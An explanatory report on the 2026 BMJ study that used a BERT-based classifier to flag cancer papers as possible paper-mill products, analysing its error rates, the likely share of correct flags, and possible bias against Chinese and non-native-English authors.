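# How publishers and research-integrity specialists responded to the 250,000 flagged cancer papers

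## What did the study do, and what does a flag mean?

A paper mill is a business that produces fake or low-quality scientific manuscripts and sells them, or authorship of them, to researchers. On 29 January 2026, *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, published *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model on cancer papers that journals had already retracted as suspected paper-mill products, then used it to screen the titles and abstracts of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%, as resembling the retracted papers. One of the study's four authors, Adrian Barnett, works at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, which issued a press release on 30 January.

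A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. A flag from the model is much weaker because it reflects only how the paper's title and abstract read.

### Paper mills and cancer research

*Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) gathered what researchers then knew about paper mills. Jennifer Byrne, who studies research fraud at the University of Sydney, also co-authored the BMJ study. Mills reportedly sell author slots on manuscripts that a journal has already accepted, at a price that can depend on the position in the author list. They also sell whole manuscripts, and datasets for customers to insert into their own. Some also submit the manuscript, sometimes to several journals at once, and may supply false names and contact details for peer reviewers where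 a journal lets authors suggest them. Byrne and colleagues hedge nearly all of this with "alleged" or "likely", which is fair because the businesses are covert and few people had studied them directly.

*Paper Mills* (Bishop, 2026) explains why peer review often fails to stop such papers. Some fakes are good enough to pass. Otherwise, a mill can pay a journal editor or place one of its own people in the job. Bishop describes how an organisation based in China offered the researcher Csaba Szabo money to help get papers published. Szabo played along to find out how it operated, and could evidently have made thousands of dollars.

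Byrne and colleagues describe the buyers as academics, students and clinicians who must publish but lack the time, training or facilities to do the research. Hospital doctors are under particular pressure where promotion depends on a publication quota, because they spend their working day treating patients. In March 2022, Byrne and colleagues searched for cancer papers that journals had retracted over the involvement of a paper mill or another undisclosed third party. They found 204, of which 186 had authors at hospitals in China.

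Cancer research suits paper mills because one common type of study, in which researchers silence a single gene in cancer cells and report what happens, is easy to fake repeatedly. These experiments yield small datasets that anyone with basic text and image software could invent, whereas faking a study of the whole genome takes about as much effort as doing one. A mill can turn the same manuscript into a new paper by substituting another of the roughly 40,000 human genes or changing the type of cancer. An honest laboratory may need years for such a study, while a mill's slowest step is probably peer review.

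Byrne noticed the pattern while working as a cancer biologist. According to Bishop, a flurry of similar articles appeared about a rare gene Byrne was studying, and their nucleotide sequences (the strings of genetic letters that specify a reagent) did not match the gene. Later screening of more than 11,700 articles, using a sequence-checking program and manual verification, found 712 with wrong sequences. Honest mistakes can explain some of these, but it is harder to explain a reagent that supposedly targets a human gene but matches nothing in the human genome. Byrne and colleagues report that many of the articles had errors of roughly this kind.

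### Who corrects the literature

Editors decide what a journal accepts and what it retracts. Publishers own or run the journals, with the largest running hundreds, and usually support the investigations, though the exact division of responsibility varies. The publisher MDPI, for example, states in *Amending the Scientific Record* that the journal's editorial board assesses each case and the editor-in-chief, not the publisher, makes the final decision. Retractions can come in bulk. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years.

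Many journals follow the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the 2025 version names paper mills among the grounds for retraction. It also advises journals to publish an expression of concern, a notice that a paper is in doubt, when resolving a credible complaint will take several months. COPE set no deadline for retractions, reasoning that cases differ too much in length.

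Retraction Watch is a blog and a database, both produced by a non-profit, the Center for Scientific Integrity. In September 2023 Crossref (2023), which runs shared infrastructure for scholarly publishing, announced that it had acquired the database and made it public. Crossref now updates the file every working day. Each entry gives reasons for the retraction, and "Paper Mill" is one of the labels. Retraction Watch staff assign the label from their reading of the journal's notice, so it is only as reliable as the notice. This matters because the BMJ study used the label to choose its training examples.

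PubPeer is a website where readers comment on published papers. Many integrity "sleuths", who look for signs of fraud in the literature, post their evidence there, though only the journal can retract a paper. Sleuths often compare images, but some look for online adverts for authorship and match them to published papers. Retraction Watch (2025) described an Iraqi university dean who had published no more than two articles in any year up to 2019 and then 120 in 2022. Two sleuths, Nick Wise and Alexander Magazinov, matched several of the dean's papers to such adverts and documented the matches on PubPeer.

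### How the classifier works

The study is based on a guess that paper mills fill in templates, changing the gene or the cancer but keeping the sentences. If they do, the repetition should show up in titles and abstracts, which are free to read even when the full paper is paywalled.

To find papers to screen, Scancar and colleagues downloaded more than 38 million records in March 2025 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. They kept English-language research articles from 1999 to 2024 that had a usable abstract, and left out reviews and clinical trials because paper mills probably use different templates for those. They then used keywords such as "carcinoma", "leukaemia" and "tumour" to pick out the cancer papers, which came from 11,632 journals.

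Next, the authors took examples of paper-mill text from the Retraction Watch database. In June 2025 it listed 5,657 retracted papers that had the "Paper Mill" label and were also in PubMed. Of these, 2,270 were in the cancer set. The authors dropped those whose abstract the journal had replaced with the retraction notice, which left 2,202.

Against these they set 2,202 control papers, meaning papers they presumed to be genuine. A random draw from the cancer literature would have brought in undetected paper-mill products, so they chose from places where they expected few:

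- about a third came from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no paper-mill retractions on record;
- about a third came from four prestigious journals (*Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*), with authors from other countries;
- 600 were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and 101 were papers by authors at Chinese institutions in the same four journals, to keep the model from treating a Chinese author's English as a sign of fraud.

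The authors looked up every control paper on PubPeer and removed any with a reported problem. They still describe the controls as proxies for good research, not as verified genuine papers.

The classifier is a version of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by current standards and takes little computing power to run over millions of abstracts. BERT can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and some abstracts are longer, so the researchers split each title and abstract into sentences. They trained the model on sentences labelled as paper mill or not, adjusting it until its predictions matched the labels as well as possible. For a new paper, the model gives each sentence a probability of being paper-mill text, and the paper's score is the simple average of those probabilities. A paper is flagged if its score passes a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold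 to keep false alarms low, although this meant missing more paper-mill papers. A more elaborate rule that took the order of the sentences into account did no better than the average.

The score is an average, so one stock phrase in an otherwise distinctive abstract changes it only a little. A flag therefore generally reflects the wording of the whole abstract.

### How well it did in tests

Sensitivity is the share of paper-mill papers that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy is the share of all test papers that it sorts correctly. Scancar and colleagues measured all three on 551 papers held back from training, and again on a larger set in which sleuths had supplied the suspected paper-mill papers.

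| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back Retraction Watch papers and controls | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) | 502 of 551 (91%) |
| Sleuths' papers and new controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) | 5,771 of 6,194 (93%) |

The second row is the more reassuring one about sensitivity, because the sleuths had found their papers through manipulated images, which the classifier does not use. It is less reassuring about specificity. The new controls came from the same Nordic countries and the same four journals as many of the old ones, so the 99% applies to papers of that sort. The classifier might well wrongly flag honest but routine studies in modest journals more often.

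The researchers also tested the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable reagents or cell lines. It flagged about 72% of them without any information about the reagents. This is decent evidence that the wording and the errors tend to occur in the same papers. A stricter test would compare that 72% with the rate among similar gene papers whose reagents are correct, because the classifier flags laboratory studies of genes more often anyway.

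QUT (2026) misreported one result from these tests. Its release of 30 January said that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time" when tested on verified examples. But 0.91 is the overall accuracy in the first test, which also counts the controls that the model correctly left unflagged. The model caught 0.87 of the paper-mill papers in that test, missing 37 of 276. With a sensitivity of 91%, it would have missed about 25. "Verified" is also too strong, because the authors say that they assumed their labels were right and that the ground truth is unknown.

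Six months later, Lacsina repeated the error in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (Gulf News, 16 July 2026), writing that the system had correctly identified known paper-mill papers about 91% of the time. Despite the July date, the 250,000 papers in the headline are the ones from January, and the story reports no new count.

### What the screening found

Flagged papers rose from around 1% of each year's cancer papers in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s (26,457 of 171,656 papers in one year). QUT puts the peak at over 16%, in 2022. The annual number of flagged papers grew close to exponentially until that year, then dipped. Scancar and colleagues suggest the dip may have occurred because publishers pushed back, paper mills moved to new templates once generative AI arrived, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

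The low early figures also need some caution. The retracted papers used to train the classifier mostly date from 2013 to 2023, so it may be poor at recognising earlier paper-mill work. This could explain some of the curve's steepness.

The study also flagged papers in prestigious journals. Among the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, the share of papers flagged rose from a low level in the early 2000s to over 10% in 2022 (3,383 of 28,991 papers).

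Gastric cancer had the highest rate of flagged papers, at 22% (18,398 of 82,690), followed by bone cancer at 21% (8,458 of 39,433) and liver cancer at 20% (26,730 of 136,719). Most other types fell between 10% and 15%, with breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers the lowest. Lung cancer had the most flagged papers, 28,435. Rates varied more by field of study than by type of cancer. They passed 10% in cancer biology, treatment development and diagnosis, but stayed under 2% in epidemiology, health policy and research on survivors' care. Mills may prefer laboratory work that is easy to invent, but the pattern could also arise because the classifier was trained mostly on papers of that kind. The screening alone cannot separate the two explanations. Rates also differed widely between countries and between publishers.

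The authors give a 95% confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90% for the overall share of papers flagged. They calculated it by redrawing papers at random from the same collection and recounting the flags, so it covers only chance variation in which papers the collection contains. It does not account for the classifier's errors, which are a far larger source of uncertainty.

### What a flag means

Scancar and colleagues describe flagging as "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct." In the QUT release, Barnett compared the classifier to a spam filter, which picks out messages that look like known spam. The classifier has no access to a paper's data, images or peer-review history. Its makers also cannot tell which features of the wording led to a particular paper's score, because a model like BERT produces a score without an explanation.

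A paper can resemble paper-mill text without having come from a mill. The authors mention original work that a mill later copied, and original work modelled on a paper-mill article. Other flagged papers may involve another kind of misconduct, and some are classifier errors. Very few of the flagged papers can have been retracted for paper-mill activity after a journal's investigation, since the authors could find only 2,270 such cancer papers.

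An unflagged paper could still come from a paper mill. In both tests, the classifier missed about 13% of the paper-mill papers that people had already identified. It could miss every paper from a mill whose templates are unlike any in the training set. The authors also calculate that if a tenth of all cancer papers came from mills, around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives, but the true proportion of mill papers is unknown.

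## How many of the flagged papers are likely to come from paper mills?

The share of flagged papers that really came from paper mills is called the positive predictive value, and neither of the study's two tests measured it. In the test on held-back Retraction Watch papers, the classifier flagged 251 papers, of which 239 (95%) had the paper-mill label. But the researchers had built that test set so that half of it came from mills. In the cancer literature as a whole, genuine papers almost certainly far outnumber fakes, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce many wrongly flagged papers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the same limitation in medicine: when investigators choose the ratio of patients to healthy controls, they cannot calculate the predictive value directly from their results. The 91% accuracy that QUT publicised comes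 from the same Retraction Watch test, so it has this limitation too.

### From error rates to correct flags

The predictive value can still be calculated if the prevalence, meaning the true share of paper-mill products among the papers screened, is known or assumed. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

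The top of the fraction is the mill papers that the classifier flags. The bottom adds the genuine papers that it flags by mistake.

Scancar and colleagues assumed that 10% of cancer papers come from mills, so 1,000 papers would include 100 from mills and 900 genuine ones. At the error rates from the Retraction Watch test, the classifier would flag about 87 of the 100 and 39 of the 900. Roughly 70% of those 126 flags would be correct, which is how they arrived at around 30% false positives. At the error rates from the sleuths' test, the classifier would wrongly flag only about 8 of the 900 genuine papers, and 92% of flags would be correct.

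The 10% assumption does not quite fit the study's own results. If it were true and the Retraction Watch error rates held, the classifier should have flagged 12.6% of the cancer literature, but it flagged 9.87%. Either mills produced less than 10% of the papers, which would put the share of correct flags below 0.7, or the error rates are wrong.

### Working backwards from the flag rate

It is possible to avoid assuming a prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that epidemiologists have had since 1978. The share of papers flagged is made up of mill papers caught and genuine papers wrongly flagged, so anyone who knows the two error rates can solve for the prevalence:

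prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimates below come from putting the BMJ paper's published counts into the formula. The paper does not include this calculation.

With the Retraction Watch error rates, about 6.7% of the cancer papers came from mills and 59% of the flags are correct, or about 153,000 papers. With the error rates from the sleuths' test, about 10.4% came from mills and 92% of the flags are correct, or about 241,000 papers. Even the lower number is nearly seventy times the 2,270 cancer papers that had a paper-mill retraction when the study was done. But an editor with 100 flagged papers could expect anything from 8 to 41 of them to be genuine, a big difference when deciding whether to write to the authors. An unflagged paper would have roughly a 1% to 1.5% chance of coming from a mill.

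Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates comes from specificity. Sensitivity was 87% in both tests, but the classifier wrongly flagged 4.4% of the controls in the Retraction Watch test and 0.9% in the sleuths' test. One possible reason is that the Retraction Watch controls included a batch of highly cited papers from Taiwan, which the sleuths' test did not have. The cancer set contains about 2.4 million genuine papers, so each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about 24,000 papers.

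Sensitivity matters much less here. If the classifier caught only half of all mill papers, with false alarms at the Retraction Watch rate, the share of correct flags would rise only from 59% to 61%. The estimated prevalence of mill papers would rise to 12%, because many more of them would have gone unflagged.

The lower estimate is also uncertain because it rests on few papers, with the classifier wrongly flagging 12 of the 275 controls. Edwards and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty, which puts the prevalence between 3.9% and 9.5%. Between about a third and just over four fifths of the flags would then be correct. In their own example, a rapid HIV test, one false positive among 32 uninfected people cut the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. The sleuths' test had 3,100 controls, and the same formula gives a narrower range of 10.1% to 10.8%. But the formula accounts only for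 chance in which controls were sampled, and a large number of controls would not correct the error if they were the wrong kind of paper.

### Would the classifier do as well on ordinary papers?

The calculation assumes that the error rates measured in the tests also apply to the papers being screened, which there is good reason to doubt. The researchers picked controls from places where they expected few fakes. Pavlou and colleagues warn that controls in this kind of study tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which makes specificity look better than it is. They cite a review of 184 studies of diagnostic tests, in which studies that chose patients and controls separately overstated performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

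A small hospital team's honest study of one gene in one cancer probably reads much more like a paper mill's study of that kind than a paper in *Cell* does. The BMJ study did not measure how often the classifier wrongly flags these honest small-team studies.

The table shows how much depends on the answer. It uses the measured sensitivity of about 87% throughout and changes only the false-alarm rate.

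| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | Cancer papers from mills | Flags that are correct | Flagged papers from mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (sleuths' test) | 10.4% | 92% | 241,000 |
| 2% | 9.3% | 82% | 213,000 |
| 4.4% (Retraction Watch test) | 6.7% | 59% | 153,000 |
| 6% | 4.8% | 42% | 110,000 |
| 8% | 2.4% | 21% | 54,000 |

If the classifier wrongly flags a little over 5% of genuine cancer papers, half of the papers it flags are genuine. The false-positive rate in the Retraction Watch test, which used favourable controls, was close to 5%.

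However, the screening results limit how high the false-alarm rate could be in some groups of papers. If the classifier flags mill papers more often than genuine ones, the share of genuine papers it wrongly flags in a group can't exceed the share of all papers it flags in that group. It flagged 2% of cancer papers from the United States, so it wrongly flagged at most about 2% of the genuine ones. For papers from the early 2000s, the limit is about 1%.

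The 4.4% rate therefore cannot be right for either group. For American papers, the formula gives a prevalence of about minus 3% at that rate. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible values like this as a sign that the error rates were wrong or came from an unsuitable sample, and they recommend estimating each group separately with its own error rates. The BMJ study lacks the data to do this, and its false-alarm rate could easily be low for American epidemiology and high for laboratory studies of single genes, where the flags are concentrated.

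False alarms on ordinary papers can be measured if some of the papers are old enough to predate what the detector looks for. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies the same correction to a detector of machine-written preprints. It ran the detector on papers from 2020 to 2022, which it treats as the period before ChatGPT, and counted every hit as a false alarm. The nearest equivalent here is the cancer literature of the early 2000s, since the first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s. The classifier flagged about 1% of that literature, very close to the 0.9% in the sleuths' test.

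That supports the higher estimate, because these were ordinary papers that nobody had picked for quality. The result may not hold for recent papers, however. MicroRNAs and long non-coding RNAs are among the most common topics in the titles of the retracted papers, but they were new or unknown subjects in cancer research when the older papers were published. An honest paper from 2020 could therefore resemble mill text much more than an honest paper from 2002 does.

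An editor should take a flag on a paper from 2021 more seriously than one on a paper from 2003, even if both papers have the same score. If the error rates from the sleuths' test held in every year, most flags from the early 2000s would be false alarms. In the early 2020s, when the classifier flagged more than 15% of each year's papers, about 95% of the flags would be correct, or 75% at the Retraction Watch error rates.

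### How good are the paper-mill labels?

All of these figures depend on the labels in the test sets being correct. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for those labels varies, partly because publishers investigate suspected fraud in different ways. The sleuths' lists are based on manipulated images, which a researcher can produce without a paper mill.

Some of the flags counted as correct may therefore belong to papers with a different problem. This may matter little to an editor, because a faked image is grounds for an investigation whoever made it, but it matters more for an estimate of how much mills have published. Conversely, if a few of the controls that the classifier flagged were undetected mill products, those flags were correct and its specificity is higher than measured. Pavlou and colleagues note that a faulty reference standard can push accuracy estimates up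 or down, depending on whether the test and the standard make the same mistakes. The classifier and its reference standard might do so here, because the classifier was trained on the same kind of label that the Retraction Watch test used to score it.

### The 873 papers with suspect reagents or cell lines

The 873 papers with wrong or unverifiable reagents or cell lines, 72% of which the classifier flagged, came from three studies by Byrne's research group:

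- Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, supplied 567 papers, and the classifier flagged 75% of them.
- Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, supplied 113 papers with the same kind of error from two high-impact journals, *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*. The classifier flagged 66%.
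- Oste and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, supplied 193 papers, of which the classifier flagged 67%. They had looked into cell lines with names such as BGC-803 and could find no publication describing how anyone had established them.

These papers are not a sample of papers known to come from mills. Park and colleagues say that some of the papers in their set "almost certainly represent the results of genuine research". Pathmendra and colleagues list several innocent ways a wrong sequence can get published, such as cut-and-paste mistakes, inexperience, faulty reference data and copying a reagent's wrong sequence from an earlier paper.

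Other errors are harder to excuse. Many of the faulty reagents that Park and colleagues found were primers, short pieces of DNA used in pairs to copy and measure a gene. Most of the affected pairs should have produced nothing, yet the papers reported the results expected from correct primers. In other papers, a control reagent that was meant to target no gene in fact targeted the gene under study, yet the papers still reported the expected results.

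Nobody knows how many of the 873 papers came from mills, so the 72% does not measure the classifier's sensitivity. If the error rates from either of the main tests applied, a little over four fifths of the papers would have come from mills. But that estimate depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags genuine single-gene cancer studies, which nobody has measured. If it flagged half of them, 72% would be consistent with only about three fifths of the papers being mill products. The classifier had not seen these papers in training, so the result makes it unlikely that it has merely memorised the retracted papers. The result does not give a direct estimate of how many of the 261,245 flags are right.

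Park and colleagues' work could supply the comparison papers that this test lacks. They screened original articles from two journals, *Gene* and *Oncology Reports*, over several years. The classifier could be run on the cancer articles in which they found no wrong sequence. Some of those articles could still come from paper mills, so the result would be an upper limit on false alarms for such papers, but it would be more relevant than a figure from *Cell*.

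### The earlier estimate of 3%

Before the BMJ study, the usual estimate for biology and medicine came from Adam Day, who runs Clear Skies, a London company that makes tools for spotting fake papers. The Conversation's *Bogus scientific papers are enriching fraudsters and slowing lifesaving medical research* reports his estimate that paper mills produced as many as 2% of all scientific works published in 2022 and closer to 3% in biology and medicine. Day added that the share might be much larger in some subfields, such as cancer.

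Scancar and colleagues compare Day's 3% with their own figure of almost 10% and note that the data, periods and criteria differ. Day's figure is for 2022, when the BMJ classifier flagged more than 15% of cancer papers, so the gap is wider when the periods match.

Day's figure is also the share of papers that software flagged. According to Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works*, the company's software looked for similarities to known mill products in about 48 million papers published since 2000. Both figures measure resemblance, but they come from different tools with different thresholds, so one can't be used to confirm the other. Cancer research may well have a worse problem than the rest of biomedicine, but a looser threshold for flagging cancer papers would produce the same kind of gap.

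### Has anyone checked a sample?

The most direct way to find the share of flags that are correct would be to investigate a random sample of the flagged papers. A PubMed search found no such audit and no independent replication of the screening, though either may exist elsewhere.

*The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) is the closest available evidence, though it predates the BMJ study and used a different method. It mapped PubMed abstracts by how similar their wording was. Retracted papers clustered in a few areas, especially research on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNAs. The researchers manually inspected one small region where journals had already retracted 11.8% of the papers. They suggest that the remaining papers in such regions may need investigating. The clustering supports the idea that retracted papers share a style, but it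 does not show how often the BMJ classifier is wrong.

An audit of 400 randomly chosen flagged papers would be enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points, if the checkers could always tell a mill product from a genuine paper. Mixing in unflagged papers from the same journals and years would keep the checkers from knowing which papers the classifier had picked. Judging each paper would be harder. A checker can confirm a wrong reagent, a duplicated image or an advert offering authorship for sale, but a competent fake may have none of these, and the raw data may be unavailable or invented too. Some mill products would pass as genuine, so the audit would probably understate how often the classifier was right.

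## Is the classifier unfair to Chinese authors, and can outsiders check it?

The classifier flagged 177,907 of the 497,672 cancer papers from Chinese institutions, or 36%, compared with just under 4% of papers from the rest of the world. Chinese papers made up 19% of those screened but 68% of those flagged. Scancar and colleagues assigned each paper to the country where its first author worked, which is only a rough guide to the author's first language.

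| Country | Flagged papers | Share of the country's cancer papers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 177,907 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 15% |
| Pakistan | 883 | 13% |
| Malaysia | 870 | 13% |
| United States | 10,511 | 2% |

Paper mills may sell far more papers in some countries than in others, but the classifier may also mistake ordinary papers from those countries for mill papers. Readers raised such objections in April and May 2026 in rapid responses, the letters that *The BMJ* posts online with its articles. The study's authors had already discussed most of these points in the paper, and the replies given here come from that discussion.

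### What the classifier learned from

A classifier learns any difference that helps tell its two sets of examples apart, even if it has nothing to do with fraud. One of the largest differences here was the country the papers came from.

Papers from Chinese institutions were, in the authors' words, "highly represented" among the mill examples. The 2022 count by Byrne's group, in which 186 of 204 retracted cancer papers had authors at Chinese hospitals, suggests a share of around 90%. Only 101 of the 2,202 control papers came from mainland China. At that 90% share, roughly 19 of every 20 mainland Chinese papers in the mill examples and controls combined would have had the paper-mill label. If the 600 Taiwanese controls were also counted, the proportion would still be about three in four.

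The 101 papers were also unusual, since all came from *Cell* and the three other prestigious journals used for controls, where very few Chinese cancer researchers publish. The model's examples labelled as genuine therefore included no routine studies from ordinary Chinese hospitals or universities, whose researchers have the most to lose from a false alarm.

Scancar and colleagues reasonably avoided ordinary Chinese papers because these might have included undetected mill products. If their results are roughly right, about 200 of 600 randomly chosen Chinese papers would have come from mills. They chose Taiwanese papers as a compromise, since most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin and the cancer collection contained only one Taiwanese paper retracted for links to a paper mill. They concede that the model may still have learned to associate Chinese scientific writing with mills, and they suggest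 that future work manually verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers.

The classifier could also recognise Chinese papers by their subject. Gastric and liver cancer are common in China, and both had among the highest flag rates. Some cell lines, such as BGC-823 and BEL-7402, appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. Both are misidentified, meaning the cells are not the type their names imply. A paper that relies on them has a problem, but an honest laboratory can buy or inherit the wrong cells. If the model learned to associate these names with fraud, it would penalise honest laboratories along with those that bought manuscripts.

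The authors also point out that China's position at the top of the table agrees with earlier research on where mill papers come from. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model learned from papers that journals had already retracted, most of them Chinese. It would probably have put China near the top even if mills elsewhere were just as busy but caught less often.

Another objection is that the researchers left out clinical trials. This is a fair criticism of the study's scope, because the 36% is a share of China's original cancer papers excluding trials, and the classifier has not been shown to work on trials, the studies that bear most directly on treatment. But the researchers excluded trials from every country, and there is no obvious reason why this would make the classifier harsher on Chinese authors.

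### The argument from missed papers

Scancar and colleagues defend the classifier mainly by pointing to the mill papers it failed to catch. It missed 433 across the two validation sets, and 90% of these had a first author in China, though Chinese papers made up only 47% of the sets. The researchers take this to mean that the model is not over-flagging Chinese authors, since it seems to miss a disproportionate number of Chinese mill papers.

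The comparison is faulty because the 47% includes the controls, which cannot be missed mill papers. It should use the Chinese share of the mill papers instead. The paper's main text does not give that share, but readers can estimate it from the published counts.

The validation sets held 3,370 suspected mill papers and 3,375 controls. About 3,170 of these 6,745 papers, or 47%, were Chinese. Given how the researchers chose the controls, nearly all the Chinese papers must have been suspected mill papers. If none of the controls were Chinese, 94% of the suspected mill papers were. If 4% of the controls were Chinese, that share falls to 90%, the same as among the misses.

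The apparent leniency then disappears. If the Chinese share is 90%, the classifier missed about 13% of both the Chinese mill papers and the others. If the share is 94%, it missed about 12% of the Chinese mill papers and 22% of the others, which would make it slightly better at catching the Chinese ones.

The same fault affects other rows of the comparison. Mill papers were almost exactly half of the validation sets, so mixing in the controls can make any group look up to twice as common among the misses as it really is. Gastric cancer made up 8% of misses and 4% of all papers, so it may be no harder for the classifier than other cancers. But papers from 2014 made up 12% of misses and only 3% of all papers. Mixing in the controls cannot explain a fourfold gap, so the classifier probably is worse at detecting mill papers from that year.

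Even with the right comparison, misses could not settle whether the classifier is fair, because they are all fake papers and the complaint is about genuine ones. Suppose a classifier flagged 87% of all Chinese papers, genuine or fake, and 87% of mill papers from other countries. It would miss 13% of the mill papers in both groups, and about 90% of its misses would be Chinese, as in the BMJ study. Its misses would look the same as the real classifier's, even though it would wrongly flag 87% of genuine Chinese papers. The real classifier is nowhere near that bad, since it flagged only 36% of Chinese papers altogether.

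The missed papers support a more modest defence. About 43 of them came from outside China, out of some 200 to 340 non-Chinese mill papers in the validation sets. The classifier therefore caught roughly four fifths or more of the non-Chinese papers, which it could hardly have done if it had learned only to recognise Chinese authors. This defence is incomplete, because a mill paper's named author may live in a different country from the person who wrote it. Scancar and colleagues mention a Russian mill that sold papers to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. Some of the non-Chinese mill papers could likewise have come from Chinese mills and have the same style as those with Chinese authors.

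### How often does it wrongly flag genuine Chinese papers?

The classifier's fairness to Chinese authors depends on whether its false-positive rate is higher for genuine Chinese papers than for similar genuine papers from elsewhere. Scancar and colleagues write that they would worry about geographical discrimination "if any country was overrepresented in the false positives", but they are somewhat reassured that there were only 39 false positives among 3,375 controls.

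But a test with hardly any Chinese controls can't produce many Chinese false positives. The Retraction Watch test had 275 controls, and if the random split kept the original proportions, only about 13 came from mainland China. Even if the classifier flagged none of those 13, its true false-positive rate for mainland Chinese papers could be as high as 20%. The 13 papers also came from the four elite journals, so they would be weak evidence about papers in ordinary journals.

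The Taiwanese controls may help explain the higher false-positive rate in the Retraction Watch test, the only test that included them. Together with the mainland Chinese controls, they made up about 88 of the 275 controls if the split was even. If the classifier wrongly flagged the other 187 at the 0.9% rate from the sleuths' test, about two of the 12 false positives would be among those 187 and ten among the 88, a rate of around 12%.

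That is a guess based on 12 papers, and some other difference between the two sets could be the cause. The authors say only that the false positives were too few to show a general pattern. Someone with the data could easily check by looking up where the 12 papers came from.

The next table shows what different rates would mean for China. It uses the correction for misclassification that the previous section applied to the whole cancer literature, with a sensitivity of 87%.

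| Genuine Chinese papers wrongly flagged | Chinese cancer papers from mills | Chinese flags that are correct | Genuine Chinese papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 40% | 99% | 2,600 |
| 4.4% | 38% | 92% | 13,000 |
| 12% | 32% | 77% | 41,000 |
| 20% | 24% | 57% | 76,000 |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 134,000 |

China's place at the top of the table of countries seems fairly secure. If the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of genuine Chinese papers, nearly a third of China's cancer papers would still come from mills. It would have to wrongly flag 36% of genuine Chinese papers for the whole Chinese figure to be an error. In the United States, mills could account for only about 2% of cancer papers even if every flag were correct, assuming that the classifier catches American mill papers as well as it catches others.

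The classifier's errors affect individual authors much more than they affect the national estimate. Between the second and third rows, the estimate of how many Chinese papers come from mills barely changes, while the number of genuine papers under suspicion triples. A classifier can be good enough to show that a country has a serious problem and still put thousands of its researchers under unfair suspicion.

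In a follow-up study, Barnett's team ran the classifier on papers from 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies sells a competing service, raised the issue of false positives again in July 2026. *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (Xu, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, reports that Day said it was unclear whether they had affected the new results. Barnett replied that some flagged papers might be genuine, but that the sample was large enough for the overall trend to hold.

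Barnett's reply works for random errors, but a larger sample doesn't correct errors that fall mostly on one group. If the classifier wrongly flags Chinese laboratory studies more often than others, any comparison between groups with different shares of these studies will be biased, however many papers it includes.

### Does it mistake non-native English for mill text?

The suspicion that software penalises non-native English comes mostly from research on a different kind of tool, detectors of AI-generated text. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems*, describes a well-known early test of seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written by people for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes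 on essays by American eighth-graders. The 18 essays that all seven detectors got wrong used especially predictable wording, which suggests that the detectors were penalising a limited range of expression.

Those detectors are now several years old, but *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen systems in which essays by English learners were again more likely to be labeled machine-written.

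Groups of writers may differ in topic as well as language, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 135,389 documents by non-native speakers before and after a native speaker edited them. The topic and the author stay the same, so a change in score must come from the language. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents, and the company has an obvious interest in the subject.

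They tested 13 detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Editing cut the rate from 17% to 8% for a detector called MAGE, but the same kind of editing raised it from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT. So a detector can be sensitive to the quality of the English, but nobody can predict from one detector how strongly another will react, or even in which direction.

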